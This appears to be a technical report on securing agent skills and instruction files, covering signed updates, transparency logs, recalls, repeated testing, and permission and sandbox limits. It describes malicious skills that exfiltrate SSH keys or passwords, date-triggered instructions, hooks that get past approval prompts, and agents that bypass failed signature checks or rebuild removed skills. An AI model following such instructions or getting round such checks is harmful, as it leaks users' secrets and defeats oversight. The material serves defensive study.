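Software that follows the specification literally can miss a freeze attack until the root file expires. In the second step, it quietly ends the check if the timestamp's version number hasn't changed, before checking whether the timestamp has expired. A server carrying out a freeze attack sends the same timestamp every time, so the software never reaches the expiry check. The software should check the timestamp's expiry date every time, even if nothing else has changed.

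### A file that an agent fetches every four hours

Suppose a publisher runs a service like Moltbook, whose agents fetch an instruction file every four hours and follow it. The author, a co-maintainer and an outside reviewer each hold one signing key, and new text needs signatures from two of them. The publisher chooses these settings:

| File | Keys | Expires after |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Two of three root keys, offline | 1 year |
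| Targets | Two of the three signing keys, offline | 90 days |
| Snapshot | One key, on an internal computer | 7 days |
| Timestamp | One key, on a separate signing server | 8 hours |

A stolen key is useless to an attacker who can't send files to the agents, so the next table assumes in every case that the attacker controls the web server.

| What else the attacker has | Can the attacker change the text? | Longest time the attacker can hold back an update |
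|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 8 hours |
| The timestamp key | No | 7 days |
| The timestamp and snapshot keys | No | 90 days |
| The same, plus one signing key | No | 90 days |
| The same, plus two signing keys | Yes | 1 year |

An attacker who controls only the web server can keep sending the last genuine timestamp until it expires. Each agent's next check after that fails, so every running agent detects the problem within 12 hours of the publisher signing that timestamp. These checks also stop the attacker from reaching any agents with malicious text. Without them, an attacker who held the server for half an hour would have reached about 1,250 of 10,000 agents, as in the earlier Moltbook calculation.

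An attacker who also has the timestamp key can sign fresh timestamps for the old snapshot until the snapshot expires. The attacker can also sign a timestamp with a version number so high that agents later reject genuine ones as outdated. To repair this, the publisher replaces the timestamp key in the root file, and each agent's software then discards its stored timestamp and snapshot.

A thief who also has the snapshot key can give newly installed agents any old text whose targets file hasn't expired, because those agents have no record of earlier versions. Agents that have already seen a newer version will refuse it.

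When an update needs two signatures, a thief with one signing key can't publish it alone but may be able to trick someone into supplying the second signature. Samuel and colleagues treat anyone who can get arbitrary files signed as if they had the key. If the reviewer approves whatever the author's account submits, a thief who takes over that account effectively has two keys. The second signer therefore has to read the changes before signing and use a different computer from the first signer.

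An attacker with two signing keys can sign new text, but agents accept it only when the snapshot and timestamp files list it. If the publisher's system automatically lists any file with two valid signatures, as some will, the attacker only has to upload the file and doesn't need the snapshot key, the timestamp key or control of the web server.

If an attacker steals the signing keys, the holders of the root keys can still recover by signing a new root file that lists replacements. Agents that receive this file will reject anything signed only with the stolen keys. But an attacker who still controls the web server can withhold the file, so the publisher must also regain the server or reach users another way. If the attacker has stolen enough root keys to sign a root file, the publisher can't repair the update channel by sending updates through it, and users need a new root file from a source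 they trust.

All of this works only if the agent cannot change the updating software or its stored root file. Otherwise, one malicious text could include an instruction to switch off the checks.

### Why different agents might receive different text

Suppose the attacker with two signing keys signs a harmless and a malicious version of the file, numbers both 42, and sends the malicious one only to a single company's agents. Every agent's checks pass. When the publisher fetches the file to check it, the server sends the harmless version.

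Cappos and colleagues identified this problem in 2008. Distributions automatically checked that mirrors were up to date, but a mirror's operator could recognise the checking server and send it clean files. Fedora also let operators choose which internet addresses their mirror would serve. The Notepad++ attackers similarly targeted selected users, and few people noticed the attack.

A transparency log makes it much harder to keep such a version secret. The log is a public list. Its operator can add entries, but nobody should be able to remove them. The agent accepts a file only if it comes with proof that the file's hash is in the log. The attacker therefore has to add the malicious version's hash to the log, where the publisher can see a release it didn't make.

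The log's software makes this proof by hashing every entry, then hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains. In a log of one million releases, an agent can confirm that one entry is present with 20 other hashes. Another short proof shows that today's log begins with all of yesterday's entries, unchanged.

A log can't stop an attack if nobody reads it. Sigstore's log recorded the malicious Red Hat packages of June 2026, but npm still released them. The publisher of an instruction file should run software that constantly checks the log and sends an alert about any unfamiliar entry.

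The log's operator could also show one list to the targeted agents and another to everyone else. Independent organisations can catch this by comparing the final hash each receives. *BVI* (2026), a design for verifying identity claims, uses a public blockchain instead, partly to avoid depending on a single log operator.

The Go programming language has a database of this kind for its packages, which lets the user's software detect any change that the author or a server in between makes to a published version. For skills, such logs exist "somewhere between rarely and not at all", according to *skills registry threat models*.

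### Releasing new text to a few agents first

Most skill registries make a new version available to every agent at once. In a staged release, a small group gets it first. For example, 100 of 10,000 agents might receive new text on the first day, 1,000 by the second, and all by the third. If someone reports an attack after 30 hours, it has reached at most 1,000 agents.

This guarantees that some agents update first, which user-chosen waiting periods do not. The publisher can fill that first group with test agents that have no access to real passwords or email, and watch what they do.

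The agents' own software has to enforce the rollout stages, since an attacker with two signing keys could otherwise release to everyone at once. Each agent could belong to a fixed group, and those in the last group could refuse any text that has been in the transparency log for less than 48 hours. They should use the log's timestamp, because the attacker can put any date in the file.

Staged release also means that agents legitimately have different versions of the text. A log lets the publisher distinguish this from a targeted attack, because the log contains every genuine version and the publisher recognises all of them.

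### Withdrawing a key

Samuel and colleagues describe two ways to end trust in a key. Implicit revocation happens automatically when a signature expires. Explicit revocation needs a message telling users' software to stop trusting the key, which an attacker who controls the server can withhold. Expiry dates therefore limit how long a revoked key remains useful to an attacker.

Someone who steals a signing key on Tuesday can sign a file and date it Monday, which can make it hard to tell the thief's signatures from the publisher's. *Notarized Agents* (2026), a design for signed records of what agents do, relies instead on the time a public log received each record. Software rejects a record signed with a revoked key if the log received it at or after the revocation time. The same rule would work for skill releases, but the publisher would have to set the revocation time to when the theft happened,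 which may be days before anyone discovered it. The design also lets software reuse its list of keys for up to 24 hours, so it could keep accepting a revoked key for that long.

### Recalling text that agents already have

TUF controls which files the software will download, but it doesn't delete a skill that a user has already installed. Removing the skill from its registry doesn't delete installed copies either, as the Paperclip clones showed.

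A recall requires the registry to publish a signed list of bad versions, identified by hash, and the agent's software to check that list before it loads a skill. The list needs an expiry date, or an attacker could keep serving an old copy that omits newly recalled versions. The registry should also be able to withdraw one version without removing the whole skill or banning its author. Some registries hide everything a banned author has published, so one false alarm can take useful skills away from many people.

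A recall may also have to interrupt the agent. Under Metere's proposal for signed skills, the software fixes the set of loaded skills when a session begins. This keeps new skills out, but a skill recalled at noon could stay in the context of a session that began that morning. The software should end any session that has loaded a recalled skill and start a new session.

Deleting a skill also leaves behind anything it added to the agent's memory. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) warns that the skill's changes to the agent's settings and the lines it added to rule files such as AGENTS.md also remain, and that the agent can't tell those lines from the user's own.

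In *OBLIVION*, Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could rebuild a skill after its owner had removed it from the list of installed skills. Traces remained in places such as saved memories, old conversations and cached files. With no defence, the agent rebuilt the skill in all 88 attack cases. Each case was built to contain enough material to make this possible, so the result shows that removing a skill from the list isn't enough to prevent rebuilding, but it doesn't measure how often agents rebuild skills in everyday use.

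The researchers then cleaned up the different places together and added a guard that tracked text from the removed skill. The guard intervened if, for example, the agent tried to save that text as a new tool. This cut successful attacks from 88 to 10 without blocking any harmless tasks. An earlier version of the guard had left three quarters of the attacks working.

Marking a memory as withdrawn may not stop the agent from using it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five agent-memory systems an old company policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve new software for release, and the new one did not. None of the systems enforced the change in every case.

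Two systems returned both policies and ranked the old one higher in every scenario, although one did so only after the researchers changed a default setting. Agents using these systems took the unsafe action in more than 40% of trials. They saw only the text of each policy, without the note that one had been revoked. Checking who wrote the memory would not have helped, because the old policy was genuine. Shen and colleagues propose checking whether a memory is still valid each time the agent reads it.

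A recall would be much easier if the agent's software labelled every saved note with the hash of each skill loaded at the time. The software could then find notes a bad skill might have influenced and withhold them until the user had reviewed them. This would also withhold some unaffected notes and miss any that a script wrote directly to disk.

### What exists for skills and tool definitions

Most of this work is still at the proposal stage for agents. SkillLedger, a small open-source project, is one of the few working tools. It offers signing through Sigstore and a public log, and by default it refuses skills that fail a check. The main evidence for how well it works is its own page, which wrongly describes the malicious ClawHub skills of early 2026 as existing skills that attackers had secretly replaced.

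*Certifying That an Agent Skill Helps* (2026) proposes that registries issue credentials for skills that improve an agent's results. The user's software would check that a credential is signed, logged and not revoked before relying on it. For agents more generally, *AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) describes a public log of agent identities and operations. The protocol is one person's draft rather than an agreed standard, and that version was due to expire in November.

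*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that an agent's software pin each tool description from an MCP server to the hash it had when first seen, and alert the user if the description changes.

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes that each server sign a record of its tool's definition, version and dependencies. Before every call, the software would check the signature, compare the definition with the approved one and refuse an older version. These checks protect against arbitrary replacement and rollback. To prevent a freeze, the software would also need to reject records that are too old.

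Even a complete set of checks leaves users exposed to a dishonest publisher. In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a signed tool for reading text in scanned documents. The tool read the text correctly, but it also kept a salary sheet from an earlier call and hid it in the next request to the permitted text-reading service. When signatures and a pinned publisher key were the only protection, the tool leaked data in all three trials.

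TUF also can't determine which registry has the right to a name. If two registries offer a skill called meeting-notes, the files from both can be valid. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) proposes a second signature from the registry and a record of which registry is responsible for which names.

### The cost for small authors

Samuel and colleagues recommend at least two keys for the root and targets roles, even in small projects, and storing them on separate systems. If both keys are on one laptop, a worm like Shai-Hulud can steal them together. One key is enough for each of the other two roles. Someone who writes skills alone may find even one signing key a nuisance.

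Thresholds protect against theft but can lock the owner out. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each key has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year and a separate 5% chance of being lost, and that one theft or loss doesn't make another more likely.

| Signatures required | Chance that a thief can sign | Chance that the owner can't |
|---|---|---|
| One key only | 5% | 5% |
| Two of two | 0.25% | 9.75% |
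| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |

Requiring signatures from two of three keys is the best compromise here, but it takes three safe places for keys, and preferably three people. If two of those people are on holiday, an urgent fix has to wait. Projects that adopt TUF don't always require two signatures for everything. Morphir's *tool release metadata*, the open-source project's rules for its own releases, requires two root signatures but only one for targets.

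Registries could manage most of the keys for skill authors. In a trial integration with PyPI, Samuel and colleagues had the registry manage the root, snapshot and timestamp keys, while each library's developers had authority over only that library. The snapshot file covered about 8,000 libraries and changed with every release. It was 1.5 MB, or 460 KB when compressed. At the same size per entry, a snapshot of a million skills would be nearly 190 MB before compression. Current TUF snapshots can be smaller because they don't have to include hashes, and a registry could reduce the size further by letting each author sign for all of their skills in one file.

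Somebody also has to renew the metadata files before they expire. Red Hat's *Updating The Update Framework metadata files* gives example lifetimes of 10 days for the timestamp and 26 weeks for everything else. Long lifetimes save work, but an agent fetching a file every four hours could receive the same frozen version about 60 times before the timestamp expired. Shorter lifetimes give better protection but cause more false alarms, because a forgotten renewal looks like a freeze attack.

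### What an agent should do when a check fails

TUF reports errors but leaves the response to the software that uses it. An agent should never follow text that has failed a check, though it may be reasonable to continue with the last version that passed.

| Problem | Possible causes | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| The server doesn't answer | A network fault or an attack | Use the last verified text until its timestamp expires, and try again |
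| The timestamp has expired | A forgotten renewal or a freeze attack | Suspend the scheduled task and tell the user |
| A signature or hash is wrong | A publishing mistake or a replaced file | Discard the download and tell the user and publisher |
| The version number has dropped | A server restored from an old backup, or a rollback attack | Discard the download and tell the user and publisher |

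Suspending a task when the update server is unreachable lets an attacker interrupt work by blocking the server, but continuing without it can be worse. In 2008, when the server that supplied security updates for Debian and Ubuntu was down, users' computers used only ordinary mirrors, which could then send them old versions. openSUSE computers stopped updating when their central server failed, which protected them from that attack.

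Expiry checks also rely on a correct clock. Malware, or an agent with administrator rights, could set the computer's clock back and make an expired file look current again.

The agent's software should handle these failures without leaving the decision to the model. A model that sees a failed signature check may work around it by downloading the file another way. Bernstein's *skills catalog* describes a tool that refuses unsigned skills unless its operator adds a special option to the install command, in which case it records that no key verified the skill. An agent that can run commands could add that option itself, so the override should require something only a person can do, such as entering a password the agent doesn't have.

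## Do reproducible builds have a counterpart for written instructions?

Reproducible builds have only a partial counterpart for written instructions. A build is reproducible if the same source code, tools and steps always produce exactly the same file, so independent people can repeat the build and compare results. This works for compiled programs inside a plugin. The text of a skill has no build to repeat, and an agent can act differently on the same text from one run to the next or after a model update. The nearest counterpart is to run a skill many times and count the harmful runs. This is a reasonable test for accidental harm, but an attacker can get around it by writing a skill that causes harm only in a situation the test doesn't include.

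### How rebuilding exposes tampering

SolarWinds' customers received a signed program that did not match its source code. Lamb and Zacchiroli (2021), in *Reproducible Builds*, explain how rebuilding reveals this kind of attack:

1. The publisher names the exact version of the source code and of every tool in the build.
2. Independent builders compile that source on their own machines and publish the hash of the result.
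3. The user's software computes the hash of the program it downloaded.
4. If that hash differs from the one most builders got, the software refuses to run the program.

An attacker would then have to take over at least half of the builders, as well as the publisher. The hard part is getting honest builders to produce identical files, because build tools often insert the date, a folder name or a username into the finished file. Dates are by far the most common cause of mismatches.

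Rebuilding can't reveal a fault that all the builders share. Thompson (1984), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, described a compiler that added a backdoor whenever it compiled the Unix login program. When it compiled its own source code, it inserted both tricks into the new compiler, as *Ken Thompson's "cc hack"* explains. The source code of the compiler and the login program stayed clean. Builders who all used that compiler would get matching hashes for the login program, even though every copy contained the backdoor. The Bootstrappable Builds project tries to avoid this by starting from a program small enough to inspect, about 6 KB in 2021, and building the other tools from there.

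### How far software distributions have got

The Linux distribution Debian has worked on reproducible builds for more than a decade. Its first mass rebuild, in September 2013, reproduced 24% of packages, according to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026). By May 2026, the figure for the coming release was 97.2% on standard PCs (Levsen, 2026, *reproduce.debian.net*). That month, Debian began to keep out of that release any new packages that nobody could reproduce and existing packages that had stopped being reproducible (Gevers, 2026, *bits from the release team*). Gevers later added that there would be exceptions.

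Other collections are further behind. *Package builds are expected to be reproducible*, a change accepted by the Fedora distribution, puts the current share of reproducible packages at 90% and sets a goal of at least 99%. In July, Reproducible Builds (2026), the project behind much of this work, summarised studies of Python packages and of F-Droid, a catalogue of open-source Android apps.

| What people rebuilt | Share identical to the published file |
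|---|---|
| Debian's coming release, standard PCs | 97.2% |
| Fedora packages | 90% |
| Old F-Droid apps that had once been reproducible | 78% |
| Popular Python packages, with two different tools | 15.4% and 19.1% |

The F-Droid figure combines two results. Researchers could still rebuild 83% of the old versions, and 94% of those came out identical. Most failures happened because other software the build needed was no longer available. Many of the differences in the Python packages were harmless, such as dates, so the low Python figures don't mean that most packages are suspect.

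Reproducible builds help only if somebody rebuilds the package and compares the result with the published version. In one experiment, npm's packaging tool produced identical archives for all 4,000 packages, but the npm registry accepts uploads with no connection to any source code. A match also doesn't show that the source is safe. Anyone who rebuilt the malicious version of postmark-mcp from the developer's own code would have got the same email-copying program.

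### What can be rebuilt in a plugin

Plugins and skills sometimes include files that a person can't easily read, such as compiled programs, zip archives or minified JavaScript. A registry could rebuild these files from source and reject any that don't match the rebuilt version. It could also reject any that come without source.

Something close to this already exists for GitHub's build steps, which often contain generated JavaScript. The April report from Reproducible Builds (2026) describes a project by Eric Cornelissen that regenerates those files and compares them bit by bit with the ones in the repository. The same method should work on plugins with little change.

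SKILL.md is different because the author's source and the published file are the same text. Rebuilding it means copying it, so comparing the two is the same hash check that a pin already provides. Some authors have a language model write their skills, and nobody could expect to regenerate that text word for word, but this matters little because a reviewer can read the result.

Written instructions are easier to verify than programs, but their effects are harder to predict. Matching hashes show only that two agents received the same words. What the agents do with those words depends on the model, which is a little like Thompson's compiler in that reading clean source doesn't tell you what the compiler will produce from it.

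### The same text on different runs

A model normally picks each token partly at random. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured how much this changes an agent's actions. Six models each did 19 tasks, such as scheduling a meeting, ten times, for 1,140 runs. The simulated tools always gave the same answer to the same request, so any variation came from the model.

The agents mostly used the same tools in the same order, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 1 means identical. The details they gave those tools, such as dates and search terms, scored 0.69. Their final answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time. Yagubyan considers the variation in details benign because it didn't predict whether a task succeeded. That is less reassuring for security, because the details can include who receives an email or which folder the agent deletes.

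Turning down a model's randomness doesn't make an agent's behavior reproducible. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times per task, with the randomness setting at zero wherever the model allowed it. Agents still often succeeded on one attempt and failed on the next. One cause is that a server groups requests differently depending on how busy it is, which slightly changes the rounding in the model's calculations. Reasoning models don't let users change the randomness setting, so ordinary randomness probably explains part of the result. The newest models in the study date from mid-2026, and consistency had improved little over two years of releases.

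An agent that always does the same thing can still be wrong. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) analysed 8,000 runs by four models. When a model behaved consistently on a hard question, its answer was wrong in 52 of 61 cases.

A skill's effect also depends on the task. *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes* (Zhang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested skills that select which part of a screenshot a model should look at before clicking. The skills raised accuracy by 10 to 18 percentage points on one collection of professional software. On another collection of desktop programs, the same skills made no difference or lowered accuracy by up to 10 points.

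### The same text after a model update

Pinning a skill to one version doesn't prevent the model that follows it from changing. *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* (2026) gave successive Claude models the same programming work, with small tests written inside the code. Haiku 3 kept all the tests in one set, Haiku 3.5 deleted every one, and Haiku 4.5 kept them all. A team whose skill relied on those tests as a safety check would have lost the check in one model update and regained it in a later one, with no change to the skill.

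*An Empirical Study of Agent Skills' Downstream Utility* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine combinations of model and harness on 87 tasks, with and without skills. Skills raised the average success rate of all nine combinations, but on 32 tasks the same skills helped some combinations and hurt others. For an exam-timetabling task, the skills recommended a demanding mathematical method. DeepSeek's model passed all three runs without the skills but ran out of time in all three with them. GPT-5.5 passed all three runs with the same skills and harness.

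The figure of 32 tasks is probably too high, because each condition had only three runs. If an agent succeeds half the time with or without a skill, comparing three runs of each would show a gain or a loss 69% of the time by chance. The timetabling case is more convincing, because the run records show the agent getting stuck on the recommended method.

Some evidence also suggests that skills carry over fairly well between models. *SkillEval* (2026) compared which tasks gained most from skills, using 18 models and 87 tasks. In 103 of the 153 pairs of models, the two models agreed on more than 70% of the comparisons, counting only those where both showed a clear difference. Zhang and colleagues found no skill that clearly switched from helpful to harmful when they moved from Claude Haiku 5.5 to Sonnet 5.5, or from Sonnet to Opus 5.5. Both moves were to a larger model from the same company,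 so they don't show what happens after a change of provider.

These studies measure whether skills are useful. SKILL-INJECT showed that resistance to malicious text differs widely between models, so changing the model could make an agent follow a malicious instruction that the old model refused.

An average score can hide changes in individual results when a model is updated. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) kept its prompts fixed while changing the model. Even in a smooth update, from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, the new model got wrong 2.3% of the judgements that the old one had got right. Anyone who retests a skill after an update should therefore compare the results case by case.

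### What 300 clean runs prove

Testers can estimate how often an agent does harm, though they can't compare its actions byte for byte. They would pin the skill's text by its hash and record the model and harness versions, much as Debian records its build tools. Each run would start in a new session with fake passwords and a request like those real users make.

If a skill causes harm in a share *p* of runs, the chance of seeing no harm in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a rate of 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if all 300 runs are clean, testers can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. When all *n* runs are clean, the 95% upper limit on the rate is approximately 3/*n*.

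The limit may still be too high for a popular skill. The last column assumes 10,000 agents that each run the skill every four hours, or 60,000 runs a day.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the harmful rate | Harmful runs a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 5,700 |
| 300 | 1% | 600 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 60 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 6 |

The calculation also assumes that testers notice every harmful run. If they miss a fifth of them, 300 apparently clean runs give a limit of about 1.25%. Repeating one request 300 times tests only that request. The result applies to only one model, so testers have to start again after a model update. Once a provider retires a hosted model, they can't repeat the old test.

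Independent testers will also disagree more often than independent builders. Suppose two teams each run a skill 300 times, and one sees three harmful runs while the other sees none. If the true rate is the same for both, all three would occur in one team's runs about a quarter of the time. With a reproducible build, one differing byte is enough to start an investigation.

### Instructions that wait

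The bound covers only situations like those in the test. Suppose a skill tells the agent to send the user's files to a stranger starting on 1 January. Testers could run it 30,000 times in November and see nothing wrong. Their bound of 0.01% would be correct for November, but every run in January could be harmful.

*Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), a paper on the survey by Liu and colleagues, points out that a skill can also wait until the user does something specific. An attacker could also use one company's email domain or a file called "payroll" as the trigger. If one user in 10,000 meets the condition, 300 runs with randomly chosen real users would have a 3% chance of including one. A test with invented users would probably include none.

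A test reveals little about a rule added to a skill unless it includes requests that need the rule. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) compared skills before and after their authors added a harmless rule. On requests that needed the rule, the share of answers following it rose by 38 to 45 percentage points. On other requests for the same skills, the corresponding share changed by only 2 to 6 points.

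Testers can deliberately vary the conditions. To find hidden causes of mismatches, Debian builds each package twice, with the second machine's clock set 18 months ahead and a different name, language and system. A skill tester could similarly change the date, the user's employer and the files. But 20 conditions that can each be present or absent make more than a million combinations, and nobody can guess every name an attacker might choose.

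Reading the skill helps here, because a condition in plain text has to appear in the words the model receives. A reviewer who finds "from 1 January" or the name of a company can set up that situation and run the skill again. Reading won't reveal a condition inside a compiled program or on a page that the agent fetches later. A vague phrase such as "when the work is confidential" also leaves the model to decide when it applies.

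## How far can permissions and isolation limit the damage?

Permissions and isolation can keep a malicious skill away from files, servers and passwords that its job doesn't require, even if the model obeys the skill completely. They do much less to prevent harm that the skill can cause with the access it needs. For example, a skill that edits documents needs permission to change them, and the same permission lets it make harmful changes.

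Suppose a skill formats Word documents, and an update adds an instruction to upload the user's private SSH key, describing this as a licence check. An SSH key is a file that lets whoever holds it log in to certain servers. Nobody has reviewed the update, and the model follows it. For the attack to succeed, the agent must read the key file and send its contents somewhere the attacker can see. Each of the barriers below can block one or both of those steps.

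### What limits a skill by default

| Platform | Default limits |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | Uses the skill's own list of allowed tools when authorising tool use; plugin scripts and hooks run with the user's full permissions |
| Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents | Ignores that list; the skill gets whatever tools the application grants |
| OpenClaw, February 2026 | Skills run with the agent's full system privileges |
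| MCP | Servers describe each tool's inputs, but not the files or network access it needs |

The comparison of Anthropic's two products comes from *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, the statement about plugin scripts from Red Hat, and the last two rows from *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*. None of these defaults would reliably stop the key upload. Even where the agent's software reads the list of allowed tools, that list was written by the skill's author, so an attacker who can edit the skill can also edit the list.

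### Capability manifests

A capability manifest is a declaration of what a skill may use, which the harness enforces. One for the formatting skill might contain:

```
files:     read and write inside the open project
commands:  scripts/format.py
network:   none
```

When the model issues a call to read the SSH key, the harness checks the call against the manifest and blocks it, because the key is outside the project. The wording of the malicious instruction makes no difference, since the harness doesn't interpret it.

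*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind. Before each tool call, the system works out which permission the action needs, then allows the action, blocks it or asks the user. A single shell command can do many things, so a second model reads the command and any script it runs, and lists the permissions they need. In one test, a document skill contained a script that claimed to back up the user's file but sent it to an attacker. The system blocked the script because the skill's manifest didn't include sending data to the web. A cleverly written script might still mislead the model that lists the permissions.

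The researchers tested 50 attacks of each type on three agents. Subtle attacks, unlike obvious ones, looked like part of the job. The last column shows how often the agents finished the user's real task during the subtle attacks.

| Agent and model | Subtle attacks that succeeded, before and after | Obvious attacks that succeeded, before and after | Real tasks finished, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
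| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78%, 54% | 56%, 36% | 93%, 93% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4-mini | 24%, 6% | 48%, 14% | 98%, 78% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 4%, 2% | 6%, 4% | 71%, 71% |
| All three | 35%, 21% | 37%, 18% | 87%, 81% |

The manifests stopped roughly half the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Codex gained the most protection but failed far more of its real tasks, probably because some manifests left out permissions that those tasks needed. Every request for a declared permission was approved during the test, so a careful user might have stopped more attacks. The attacks that still succeeded typically used permissions the skill needed anyway.

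The results also depend on the manifests having been written by two researchers from the original, harmless skills, before the attack text was added. A dishonest skill author would declare network access. Manifests are therefore best suited to guarding against changes made after approval. The harness can store the permissions that the user approved for the first version and apply them to every later one, asking again only if an update needs more. It has to keep the stored permissions outside the skill's folder, or an update could rewrite the manifest along with the instructions.

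### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox enforces similar limits through the operating system. If it contains only the open project, no program inside it can open the key file. The restriction also covers scripts and any programs they start, so nobody has to predict what a script will do. Metere points out that an ordinary sandbox can't check whether an action matches what the user approved. Someone still has to set the sandbox's limits, and the manifest is a sensible place to get them.

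The sandbox must also cover everything the plugin can start. If it covers only the commands the model requests, a session-start hook can still read the key. Secrets inside the project remain exposed too, and developers often keep passwords in its settings file. Some sandboxes are also weak. *RuntimeTickets* (Gao, Liu and He, 2026) cites a test in which OpenClaw, without added defences, blocked only 17% of escape attempts on average.

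A network allow-list names the servers that programs in the sandbox may contact. The list can be empty for the formatting skill, and the upload then fails even if the agent has already read the key. Many other skills need some network access, and an attacker may be able to use a server already on the list.

Gao and colleagues built 60 pairs of skills from published collections, each with a malicious version and a harmless one. They tested an allow-list of addresses on the pairs whose attacks involved sending data out, using only attacks that the agent attempted when nothing blocked them. The allow-list let 75% of these attacks through. In the paper's main example, a skill emails a report to the person named in the task, then emails a file of passwords to the same address. An attacker who can read email sent to that address would get the passwords. The 75% reflects how many attacks in this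 collection used permitted addresses, so it doesn't measure how well allow-lists work against attackers in general.

### Limits for each task

Whether an action is acceptable often depends on what the user asked for. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) describes a real skill called deep-work, which records and charts periods of concentrated work. If a user asked to see the last seven days, the skill also told the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram and to collect network settings and the user's command history. A user might want to share a report on another occasion, but this request didn't call for it.

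To find such cases, the researchers generated tasks for each skill and ran them with and without the suspicious action. They counted an action as excessive if the user's request didn't authorise it or if the task succeeded without it. Of 68,312 skills, 6,590 (9.6%) took at least one excessive action. The researchers then rewrote skills so that these actions happened only when the task called for them, which cut excessive actions by 89% without breaking any test tasks. But if the action is an English instruction, this repair probably depends on the model following the rewritten text. An update to the skill could also undo the repair.

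Gao and colleagues enforce task limits outside the model. Before the skill runs, a language model drafts a set of rules for the task, which the researchers call a ticket. Ordinary software then checks each outgoing message against three conditions:

1. The recipient is the one named in the task.
2. The contents pass a test for the kind of file the task should produce.
3. The total amount sent, including this message, is within the task's limit.

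With tickets, the system stopped every attempted attack and blocked no harmless runs. It refused to send the password file, even to an allowed recipient, because the file wasn't a report. The model that drafts the ticket reads the skill, so malicious text in the skill could influence the draft. But the software accepts a ticket only if it stays within the existing limits, and the skill can't change the ticket once the task begins.

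This worked partly because the researchers had specified the recipient, contents and limit for every task. A user who types "tidy this up and send it round" specifies none of them. The second condition also depends on how strict its test is. A test that accepts any valid Word document would accept one with the SSH key pasted on the last page. Tickets limit only what leaves the computer, so they wouldn't stop a skill from deleting local files.

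### Keeping credentials out of reach

A key is safest where the agent can't read it. A program called ssh-agent can hold an SSH key and use it to answer a server's login check, so other programs can log in without seeing the key. For web services, a proxy outside the sandbox can add the password to each request the agent sends. A malicious skill could still misuse these connections while it was running, but the attacker couldn't copy the key or password and use it later.

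If the agent has to hold a credential itself, the credential should expire quickly and permit only what the task needs. A thief can do much less with a token that lasts 15 minutes and allows reading one folder than with a permanent password for the whole account.

Skills can also leak credentials without malicious intent. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, took a random sample of 17,022 skills from the SkillsMP catalogue. They searched for code and text that handled credentials, then ran 3,156 suspicious skills with fake passwords and keys. They confirmed leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1% of the sample. The leaks were careless in 437 skills and malicious in 83.

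Debugging output caused 73% of the problems in the carelessly written skills. An author adds a line that prints a token while testing a script, then forgets to remove it. When an agent runs the script, the token enters the context window, and an attacker can later instruct the model to repeat it. A carelessly written skill can therefore expose a credential that a malicious skill could not have read from disk.

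The paper reports that 466 of the 520 skills leaked during normal use, but this seems too high. By its own breakdown, 237 of the 520 behaved normally until the researchers hid an attack in the material those skills were processing.

Some authors had also written their own passwords or keys into their skills. They removed these from 107 repositories, but the same credentials remained in more than 50 forks. Deleting a leaked credential doesn't make it safe, so the owner has to cancel it. Short-lived credentials would have expired even if nobody found the copies.

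### Asking a person

A request for approval can stop the upload if it shows the user which file will be sent and where. Most people would refuse to "send your private SSH key to an unknown server", but they might well approve "run the formatting script". The harness should therefore write the request from the actual file and address instead of using the model's description. If a running script tries to connect to a server, the sandbox can pause it and ask the user then.

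As with requests to approve updates, too many permission requests make people careless. Pan and colleagues classed 53% of the permissions requested by 1,260 real skills as "dangerous", a level at which their design asks the user for approval. Writing a file is in that group, even though the formatting skill does it every time it runs. Someone who formats 20 documents a day would have to answer at least 20 harmless requests, and might approve the upload out of habit.

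The system lets users approve a permission for the rest of the session, so it asks less often. The approval keeps any limits in the manifest, so permission to write in the project doesn't extend to other folders. The system would use the user's attention better if it allowed routine actions inside the sandbox and asked only about actions that leave it or can't be undone.

The harness also has to prevent third-party code from answering or suppressing questions meant for the user. Red Hat describes a demonstration by the security company PromptArmor in which a malicious hook got past Claude Code's approval prompt and the user's files were then stolen.

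### What the proofs cover

Two research projects offer mathematical proofs that a skill will stay within its declared permissions. The proofs are useful, but they cover less than readers might expect.

SkillFortify, the tool described in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, checks a skill before installation. It considers eight resources, including files, the network and shell commands, and gives each one of four levels: none, read, write or admin. A web address in the skill implies at least "read" for the network, and an upload command implies "write". The tool then checks that, for every resource,

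inferred level ≤ declared level.

The paper proves that, within the tool's model of skills, a skill that follows this rule can't exceed its declared levels in any run. If the formatting skill declares no network access, the upload command breaks the rule. But if it declares network write access, the upload is within its limits, because the levels don't specify which file or address. A separate search for known attack patterns might still catch it.

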